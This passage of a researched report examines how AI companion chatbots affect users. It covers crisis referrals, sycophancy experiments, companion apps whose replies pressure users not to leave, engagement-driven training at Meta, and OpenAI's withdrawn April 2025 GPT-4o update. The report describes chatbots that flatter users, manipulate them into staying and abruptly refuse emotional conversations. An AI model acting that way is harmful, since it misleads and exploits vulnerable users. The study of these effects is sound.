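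The survey also suggests why a referral may not work. The most common reason for using AI instead of a person, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone. About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant looked after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to watch him if she went into hospital, a problem that a hotline number doesn't solve.

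People at higher risk were less keen on being referred to other help. Participants ranked six possible replies to a message about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers scored how far each person preferred crisis resources or human contact to further conversation with the chatbot. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. Participants disagreed most about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources.

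### The community-helper alternative

Kaveladze and colleagues blame fear of liability for stock referrals followed by a refusal. They argue that these responses can put people off seeking help. Some users cannot afford the help on offer or have had bad experiences with it, and a teenager talking about their distress for the first time may take the stock reply as a sign that it was a mistake to speak.

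Under one proposal, chatbots would act more like community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise a crisis, calm the person down and connect them with support. After noticing a warning sign, the chatbot would ask directly about the danger and respond in proportion to it. It would keep talking with the user before and during the referral, and they would work out a realistic next step together, which might be a local support group, telehealth counselling or help with housing. If the user was willing, the chatbot could help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. It would also be open about its limits and tell users that trained people are more reliable.

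This fits the finding that people often avoid asking for help because of the possible consequences. But a chatbot can't go and look for someone who stops replying, whereas a teacher can notice that a pupil is missing the next morning. OpenAI's safeguards have also been least reliable in longer conversations, so the proposal depends on good control of the replies. Kaveladze and colleagues point out that if a chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend, it would be jarring for it to turn suddenly into a crisis counsellor, but inappropriate for it to stay in character. They also limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents.

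The authors have a commercial interest in the question. Seven of the 14 worked at Microsoft while writing the paper, and Microsoft Research supported it. Microsoft could benefit from the paper's suggested safe harbour, a rule that would shield companies from liability if they followed agreed guidelines. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper discloses all of this, and its argument may still be right. However, it is a proposal and reports no trial of such a chatbot. It cites a study by Ajmani and colleagues in support, and all ten of that study's authors also co-wrote this paper.

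Some companies have moved away from the design it criticises, at least in their stated policies. Anthropic says Claude should stay supportive while encouraging human contact, and Meta says its chatbot should not end these conversations too abruptly.

### Whether an abrupt refusal causes harm of its own

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, go further and argue that a refusal can itself injure the user. They use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm caused when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotional conversation because of a safety rule. They suggest that people who confide in a chatbot and feel understood come to rely on the sense of safety this gives them. A sudden refusal removes it when they need it most, and they may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to ask anyone for help. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist dropping a client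 without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

They propose instead that the chatbot explain its limits before a crisis, then acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain words and offer a choice of next steps. It would also make clear that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault.

Almost none of this has been tested directly. Ni and Yang call their paper a conceptual framework and their alternative a hypothesis. Their main example is one anonymous post from a user whose conversation was cut off by a safety warning. Varadarajan and colleagues offer some indirect support, because people who received more generic or repetitive replies also reported worse outcomes. But a generic reply is not necessarily a refusal, and people in greater distress may both trigger more stock replies and feel worse afterwards.

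The proposed replacement, a kinder refusal, could also cause harm by strengthening the attachment that makes refusals painful. In one sample reply, the chatbot says it looks forward to the user coming back to continue their work together. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot encouraged them to keep talking reported somewhat more reliance on it. Researchers would need to measure both whether users felt better and whether they contacted another person.

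### A clear duty that begins late

There are good reasons to hold companies accountable for their crisis responses. Failure can end in a death, and an explicit message from a user makes it clear when the duty to respond begins. Outsiders can also check much of the response. A tester can send a message that signals danger and see whether a referral appears, and a regulator can ask how many conversations the company flagged, how long reviewers took and how many alerts they sent. Some laws already require companies to have a crisis protocol.

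It is less clear when the duty should begin for many people who consider themselves in crisis. Only four of the 53 people in Ajmani's study described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to AI. The others were dealing with events such as a death or a partner's infidelity, a worsening mental illness, or feeling overwhelmed by their lives. A duty that began only with explicit suicidal intent would have missed most of these people. Companies might also focus on what regulators can see. They could show a hotline message every time without anyone finding out whether it helped.

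The main objection is that a crisis response comes too late. By week 9, Ruth has stopped seeing the friends a good referral would suggest she contact. Some real users are in a similar position. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey cannot show whether AI replaced other support or filled a gap. Either way, these users have the fewest people to turn to when the chatbot refers them elsewhere.

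Josh Golin, who runs the US children's advocacy group Fairplay, made a related objection to Meta's earlier alerts about teenagers' Instagram searches. He told Fortune (2026) that the company was "shifting the burden to parents" instead of fixing its products' design, and that children whose parents don't use the supervision tools deserve protection too. His objection also applies to alerts about chatbot conversations, which reach only families that have set them up.

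But some crises have little to do with the chatbot. In Ajmani's study, 40% of people turned to AI after something painful had happened with another person, such as a family argument. Changing how a chatbot holds people's attention would not have prevented these events. Some of these people would still have opened the chatbot, and its maker would still have needed a way to recognise the danger and help them reach someone.

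## Product features that shape long-run use

Ruth's chatbot had a warm tone, a memory and a closing question from the start. Features like these could increase a user's reliance, meaning how much they turn to the chatbot for support and how hard they would find it to stop. Researchers have tested some of these features in experiments but have barely studied others.

| Feature | How it could deepen reliance | Experimental evidence |
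|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic cues | Users bring habits from human relationships, such as loyalty and politeness. | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Validation by default | Agreement feels like understanding, and other people seem harder work by comparison. | Several experiments, one lasting three weeks |
| Replies that resist a goodbye | The user becomes curious or annoyed, or feels rude for leaving. | Experiments on how long people stay |
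| Closing questions | A question calls for an answer, so the conversation has no natural end. | Little direct evidence |
| Memory | The user no longer has to explain their situation, and would lose that history by leaving. | Little direct evidence |
| Constant availability | The chatbot replies at once, even when friends are asleep. | Little direct evidence |
| Messages the chatbot sends first | A notification brings back someone who had not decided to open the app. | Little direct evidence |

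### A human voice and a warm manner

The largest test of a human-like voice is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

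People spent the most time with the engaging voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. This comparison leaves out any dependence that a voice causes by lengthening conversations. The advantages of voice shrank as daily use rose. With heavy use, the neutral voice was linked to less socialising and more compulsive use than text was.

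People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on ChatGPT. Among heavy users, the group with non-personal topics was more dependent. A company that discouraged only emotional conversations might therefore miss some people who become dependent.

Making a model sound warmer can also change what it tells people. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from ordinary chatbot conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on these replies, then compared each with its original version on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

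The warm models were 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer. The gap rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. The researchers also trained three of the models to sound colder. These made at most slightly more errors than the originals, and sometimes far fewer, so the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, seems to have caused the extra errors.

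The result for sadness is worrying for emotional support because many users are sad. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the problem. But the study tested models, not people, and mostly used questions with checkable answers, unlike "should I leave him?" Companies also use more elaborate training and may be able to teach a model to disagree kindly.

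### Validation by default

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

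They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. After eight rounds, the people with the supportive model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this last result, which measures stated intention after a single conversation rather than habitual use.

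Another of the experiments compared replies in a warm, human-like style with replies in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how people judged the conflict. Together with the results on warmth training, this suggests that a friendly tone itself may do less damage than the agreement that tends to come with it.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison model criticised people, so their study could not separate the effect of flattery from the effect of hearing no criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral model that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a single-conversation study of 1,099 people, the sycophantic model did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral model did. Some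 of the earlier effect may therefore have come from the criticism, although the two studies used different measures.

The main study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. A control group used no AI, and everyone else had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. At the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its contact with other people than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The measure was also exploratory, so another study needs to confirm the result.

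The neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. However, this group did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, and its emotional wellbeing was no different.

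This is the closest experimental evidence for what happened to Ruth by week 6, but it lacks the most important part, since nobody in the study measurably withdrew from their friends. The researchers also chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use might have a weaker effect. But three weeks is short, and small changes could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

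Letting users choose a less flattering style may not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three models without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Replies that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps answer a goodbye by giving the user a reason to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye and checked whether the reply used emotional pressure. Replies did so 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, never did. The paper reports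 an average of 37.4% across the other five.

The audit cannot show whether anyone at these companies designed the replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without anyone intending it. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies, and the other companies could find them in their own logs.

In an experiment testing whether the replies work, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table includes results from both experiments.

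| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
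| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest, and it made them no more likely to want to stop using the app than a neutral farewell did. If losing users were the penalty for manipulation, companies would probably drop the crude pleas and keep the hint.

The hint made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment, and some of the other replies kept people talking partly by making them angry. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One user reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

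These effects are large in relative terms, but even the hint added less than a minute and a half, in a paid study with a chatbot the person had just started using. The researchers did not measure whether people came back the next day, slept less or felt worse. In three sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, although the share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest. The tactic would therefore mostly reach the people who already use the app most.

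### Features with little direct evidence

A *closing question* may draw on the same politeness that kept people talking after a goodbye, since the user has to ignore the question to leave. Some closing questions are useful. "Have you told your sister?" might prompt the user to end the chat and have a better conversation with her. A company could test the effects of closing questions by removing them for a random group of users and comparing that group with other users on how long they stay, when they stop at night and how they feel a month later.

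*Memory* could make a chatbot seem more understanding, but it isn't necessary for that. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and users of the sycophantic model still felt more understood over the weeks. The researchers suggest that memory could strengthen the effect because users would have less to explain. Memory might also make the product safer. OpenAI's safety summaries are a form of memory. A chatbot that keeps no record of past conversations cannot detect that Ruth has stopped mentioning her friends.

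Constant availability is both a benefit and a risk. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the reasons relationships with AI companions can become so close. A chatbot may be the only support available to someone awake and frightened at 3 a.m., but people who always have one may stop ringing anyone. The trials provide little evidence on this because they asked people for a short session each day, and few participants would have talked to a chatbot all night.

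*Messages the chatbot sends first* take the decision to start a conversation away from the user. If a hint can delay someone who is leaving, a similar hint in a notification might bring them back, though this is a guess. These messages could also help, for example if a check-in the morning after a crisis reaches someone who would not have asked for help again. The message's purpose probably matters more than who starts the conversation.

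### Why heavy users may fare worse

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned people to a voice and a type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. The link between longer use and worse outcomes therefore doesn't establish that longer use caused them.

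Comparing heavy users with light users can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are becoming lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as divorce. Half of these 100 become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 900. That makes 140 heavy users, of whom 50 (36%) are becoming lonelier, and 860 light users, of whom 50 (6%) are. The rate is about six times higher among heavy users even though the chatbot has harmed nobody.

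The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which only partly solves this problem, because a later event such as a divorce in week 2 could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Selection can also hide harm if people whom a chatbot upsets stop using it and so count as light users.

The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Measuring the effects of heavy use would require randomly varying how much people use the chatbot, for example by giving some users a daily limit.

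### Trials that found no harm, or some benefit

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

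Replika did not prove habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of those from the word-game group said they had kept playing. More vulnerable participants, such as those with low self-esteem or more mental health problems, did not report larger social effects than the others.

These results count against the idea that a companion app harms or hooks the average person within three weeks. They are weaker evidence about the people of most concern, those who choose such an app themselves and use it for hours. With only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the study also would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

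People who saw Replika as more human-like reported more positive effects on their relationships. A separate questionnaire about their social lives showed no such link, so their reports may reflect their feelings about Replika more than any change in their friendships.

Guingrich and Graziano also review earlier studies, whose findings are fairly reassuring too. In a five-week study of 149 people, those who used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent, and they grew to like spending time with other people more. In an older study, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and their interest in it faded.

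There is also evidence that companionship from a chatbot can help. Replika users have reported feeling less lonely and, in one study, having fewer suicidal thoughts. These reports come from people who chose the app and, usually, kept using it. An earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it found that talking to an AI companion itself reduced loneliness. They attributed the relief to feeling heard.

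Feeling understood also explains much of what Ibrahim and colleagues found. The same feeling that comforts a lonely person may make their friends seem slightly disappointing, so a company may not be able to remove the risk without losing some of the comfort. The balance could also differ between people. Someone with no friends to compare with the chatbot has less to lose and more to gain from its companionship.

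### When a company takes something away

Changing a chatbot can hurt people who have become attached to it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that had taken part in it now changed the subject.

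De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. The daily number of negative posts rose from 23 before the change to 141 after it. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721), and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

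Upset users are more likely to post, so these figures cannot show how many people suffered. But the change hit everyone at about the same time, whatever was happening in their lives, so the reaction is harder to attribute to the kind of person who becomes a heavy user.

The researchers also asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 if the update made their companion cold and distant, compared with 8 if nothing changed. Offering to restore the old version reduced the first rating to 39. In a similar experiment, people expected to mourn more even after an upgrade, one that let their companion talk to thousands of other users and fall in love with hundreds of them. However, people may not predict their own feelings well.

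OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users compared it to losing a friend, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not how many, or whether losing it made them ill.

A company that wants to fix a harmful feature has to consider the people who already depend on it. It could warn them, make the change gradually or let them use the old version for a while. Letting them use the old version is risky, because the older GPT-4o gave more undesired replies than the updated GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests.

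### From single features to serious harm

The experiments support fairly narrow claims. Validation makes people more willing to return to a chatbot and may make other people seem slightly less satisfying, and a well-chosen hook delays people who are trying to leave. A company doesn't need proof of serious harm to justify removing the hook, because users would lose almost nothing they enjoy.

None of the trials shows that a feature caused a breakdown, a lasting addiction or a death, and none was large enough to rule it out. If a serious outcome affected one user in 10,000 during a trial and a feature doubled that risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of these trials had 1,364 people in total. Only the companies have enough users for a trial of that size. It would be hard to justify exposing people to a feature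 to see whether it endangers them, but easier to defend removing a suspect feature for half of the users.

The experiments also isolate features that real products combine. The combined effect could be larger than the separate effects suggest, or a good feature could offset a bad one. For example, a chatbot that remembers the name of a user's friend could ask whether that friend has called.

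## How engagement and user approval get into a model

A chatbot can become more flattering, or harder to leave, without anyone at the company asking for it. Suppose a company earns more when people keep using its chatbot, so its managers track the share of users who come back each day. Engineers build several versions of the model and run an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and compares the results. The company then releases the version with the highest share of returning users.

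Users' reactions can also enter earlier, during training. The company may turn thumbs-up clicks into a reward signal, a score used to train the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. A company that never trained on clicks could still end up with a similar product if it repeatedly built ten versions and kept the one people returned to most. Its chatbot would gradually get better at bringing people back. Some of the improvement would come from better answers and some might come from flattery, but the company could not tell how much came from each by looking at the return rate.

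### A worked example

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her colleague. One reply challenges her decision and another validates it. The company scores each reply as quality plus *w* times user approval, where *w* is the weight it gives to approval. The challenging reply has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.4, and the validating reply has 0.6 and 0.9.

If the weight *w* is 0, the challenging reply scores 0.8 and the validating reply scores 0.6. At 0.2, the challenging reply still scores higher, 0.88 to 0.78. At 0.4, both score 0.96. Above 0.4, the validating reply scores higher, so training makes validation more likely even though nobody asked for flattery.

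The validating reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.4, which is the gap in quality (0.2) divided by the gap in approval (0.5). If that reply were dangerous and its quality only 0.3, *w* would have to exceed 1. But if the people rating quality also favored agreement and gave it 0.7, any weight above 0.2 would be enough. Approval therefore has the most influence where replies differ little in measured quality. That probably includes a lot of personal advice, which raters can't check against a correct answer.

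### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta has tried something close to this on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply from the company's assistant, Meta AI, would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed and varying the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

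| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

These weights are not directly comparable with *w*, because the researchers trained for each goal on a separate set of prompts. The pattern is the same, though, with helpfulness falling somewhat as approval rose. Safety scores also fell. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes scored appropriate refusals lower.

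Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. But the training made the assistant's tone more cheerful in general, including for people who never click anything. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. But the versions trained on hearts asked about half as many closing questions and sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. People often give a heart at the end of a chat, and the model had learned to end chats. Training for approval can therefore shorten conversations, so it is not the same as training for time spent.

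### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

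The model, known internally as HH, did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

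Accounts differ on how clear the internal warnings were. Employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH was too inclined to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in hands-on testing. The difference matters for blame because the employees describe OpenAI releasing a model after its own staff had identified the fault, while the company describes overriding a vague unease.

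OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to testers' impressions, and released the model over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

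In the postmortem, OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It conceded that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional reliance. It also admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

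Vecchione and colleagues quote OpenAI as writing in its postmortem that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern". Those words do not appear in the postmortem, but their substance is close to OpenAI's statement that it needed to start treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

The rollback did not completely remove the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the March version that the rollback restored, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

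### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' judgment, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let some users test new models early and give feedback directly. In August 2025 it added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating.

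Outsiders have difficulty checking the promise to block a launch, because the public rarely hears about a model that a company held back. A partial test is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, even though the model's performance had declined in long simulated conversations about self-harm. As in 2025, OpenAI gave good live results more weight than a warning from before the release. This time the live results measured undesirable replies rather than popularity, and OpenAI published the discrepancy between the simulated and live results.

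### What subscriptions, advertising and companion apps reward

A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether someone sends ten messages a month or ten thousand, but the company pays for the computing power each message uses. The most profitable subscriber uses the chatbot just enough to keep paying. The company therefore has little reason to prolong conversations, but it still benefits if people feel they would miss the product. After users protested in August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, which made attachment to an old model a reason to subscribe.

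Advertising can make longer use more valuable to the company. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. By October 21, the ads reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) reported that the ads appear on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. When the test began, OpenAI let free users turn ads off if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

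Advertisers can pay OpenAI per view or per click, according to its advertiser help page. Payment per view rewards long conversations more directly, since each extra reply is another place for an ad. Payment per click rewards conversations in which the user is close to buying something. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the ad-selection system interprets what a user wants over several turns. A longer conversation may therefore also help it choose ads.

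Emotional conversations may earn little ad revenue directly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) excluded ads near mental health and other sensitive topics, and from accounts the company believes belong to minors. OpenAI's ad policies also define a "personal vulnerability" category that includes grief, loneliness and relationship distress. Ruth's nightly talks might therefore bring in nothing, although a quarrel with a colleague may not count as a sensitive topic. But if those talks make ChatGPT where she goes first when she needs a new laptop, the company still profits from them.

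Ad revenue per user is still small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, counting the many who see no ads, while a Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year at the launch price. Ad revenue would have to grow a great deal to matter as much as subscriptions, but a company pursuing that growth may feel the pressure well before then.

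A companion app can charge for the relationship itself. Replika began charging for erotic messages while it still ran on OpenAI's technology. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that distraught users posted in online forums about needing their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. When a company sells access to something users already depend on, stronger attachment can lead directly to more sales. Replika is only one product at one time, however, and an app that charged a flat fee for everything would have incentives closer to those of an ordinary subscription.

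### Documents that state the goal

The clearest published evidence that a company trained for engagement concerns Meta's AI characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) defines its goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth is how active people were, counting only those who used the characters at all.

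Meta released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. Seven increased engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Paid annotators compared possible replies by how engaging they were, and their choices supplied the main reward signal. Meta also selected some of the training examples using a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

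Engagement can rise because a product gets better. The characters also became much better at following their creators' instructions, and Meta screened each version for safety. Measuring engagement even revealed one bad version, whose training had relied too heavily on predicted preferences. It used far more emojis, but depth fell by 2.9% when real users tried it. A target of this kind discourages tricks that people tire of within a week, but not a habit that harms them over several months, and neither breadth nor depth measures how users feel.

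Leaked guidelines provide similar evidence about chatbots' unprompted messages. In 2025 Business Insider obtained documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm working on a Meta training project called Project Omni. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes their description of follow-up messages that would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". Stuff reported that Meta confirmed it was working on the feature. According to Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend*, a chatbot would write only to someone who had started a chat and exchanged at least five messages with it. This limit excludes strangers but still allows messages to the people most likely to respond. The guidelines show that retention was a purpose of the feature, but not whether the messages worked or harmed anyone.

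OpenAI's usage targets are known mainly through its employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which some colleagues found controversial. Four employees said that in October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by year's end.

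### Whether companies optimise for engagement

Vecchione and colleagues claim that chatbots are optimised for continuous engagement. Their interviews and diaries can show that users find a product hard to stop using, but not what its maker trained it to do. Company records are better evidence of that, and they support different versions of the claim for different products.

*Deliberate targeting* means a company trains a model, or chooses between models, to increase use. Nie and colleagues document this for Meta's characters. Their paper doesn't equate depth with minutes spent, so it is stronger evidence that Meta targeted engagement than that it targeted time. No comparable document has come out for ChatGPT. The closest evidence is the employees' account of HH, in which a higher rate of daily return helped one version win.

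The GPT-4o update fits *approval with a side effect* better. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal because it is often useful, but the result was a model that pleased people too much. Such a company may not have wanted the harm, but after April 2025 no large developer could reasonably call it unforeseeable. Some people at OpenAI had worried about it much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there and tested its technology in 2020 because of Replika, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

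*Ordinary competition for users* is common to almost every consumer business. A faster app or better search could meet a target of 5% more daily users, so we can infer little about the model's behaviour from the target alone. The October message is more troubling because it reportedly linked the shortfall to the safer model. If that led anyone to make ChatGPT more validating again, the change would count as deliberate targeting.

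OpenAI says in its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A spokeswoman told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that the product is useful. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI tries to get people to use ChatGPT more often. Someone who switches from an hour every Sunday to three minutes every day cuts their weekly time from 60 minutes to 21, but counts as a daily user on seven days a week instead of one.

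A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI's pledge about users' time would be harder to keep than its promises about personal data. Communicate reported that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the commercial incentives of advertising. The company maintains that it ranks user trust above revenue. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions how users could trust a model trained to generate ad revenue. OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers. Even if no ad directly changed an answer, ad revenue could still shape answers over time if the company considered it when choosing which version of the model to release.

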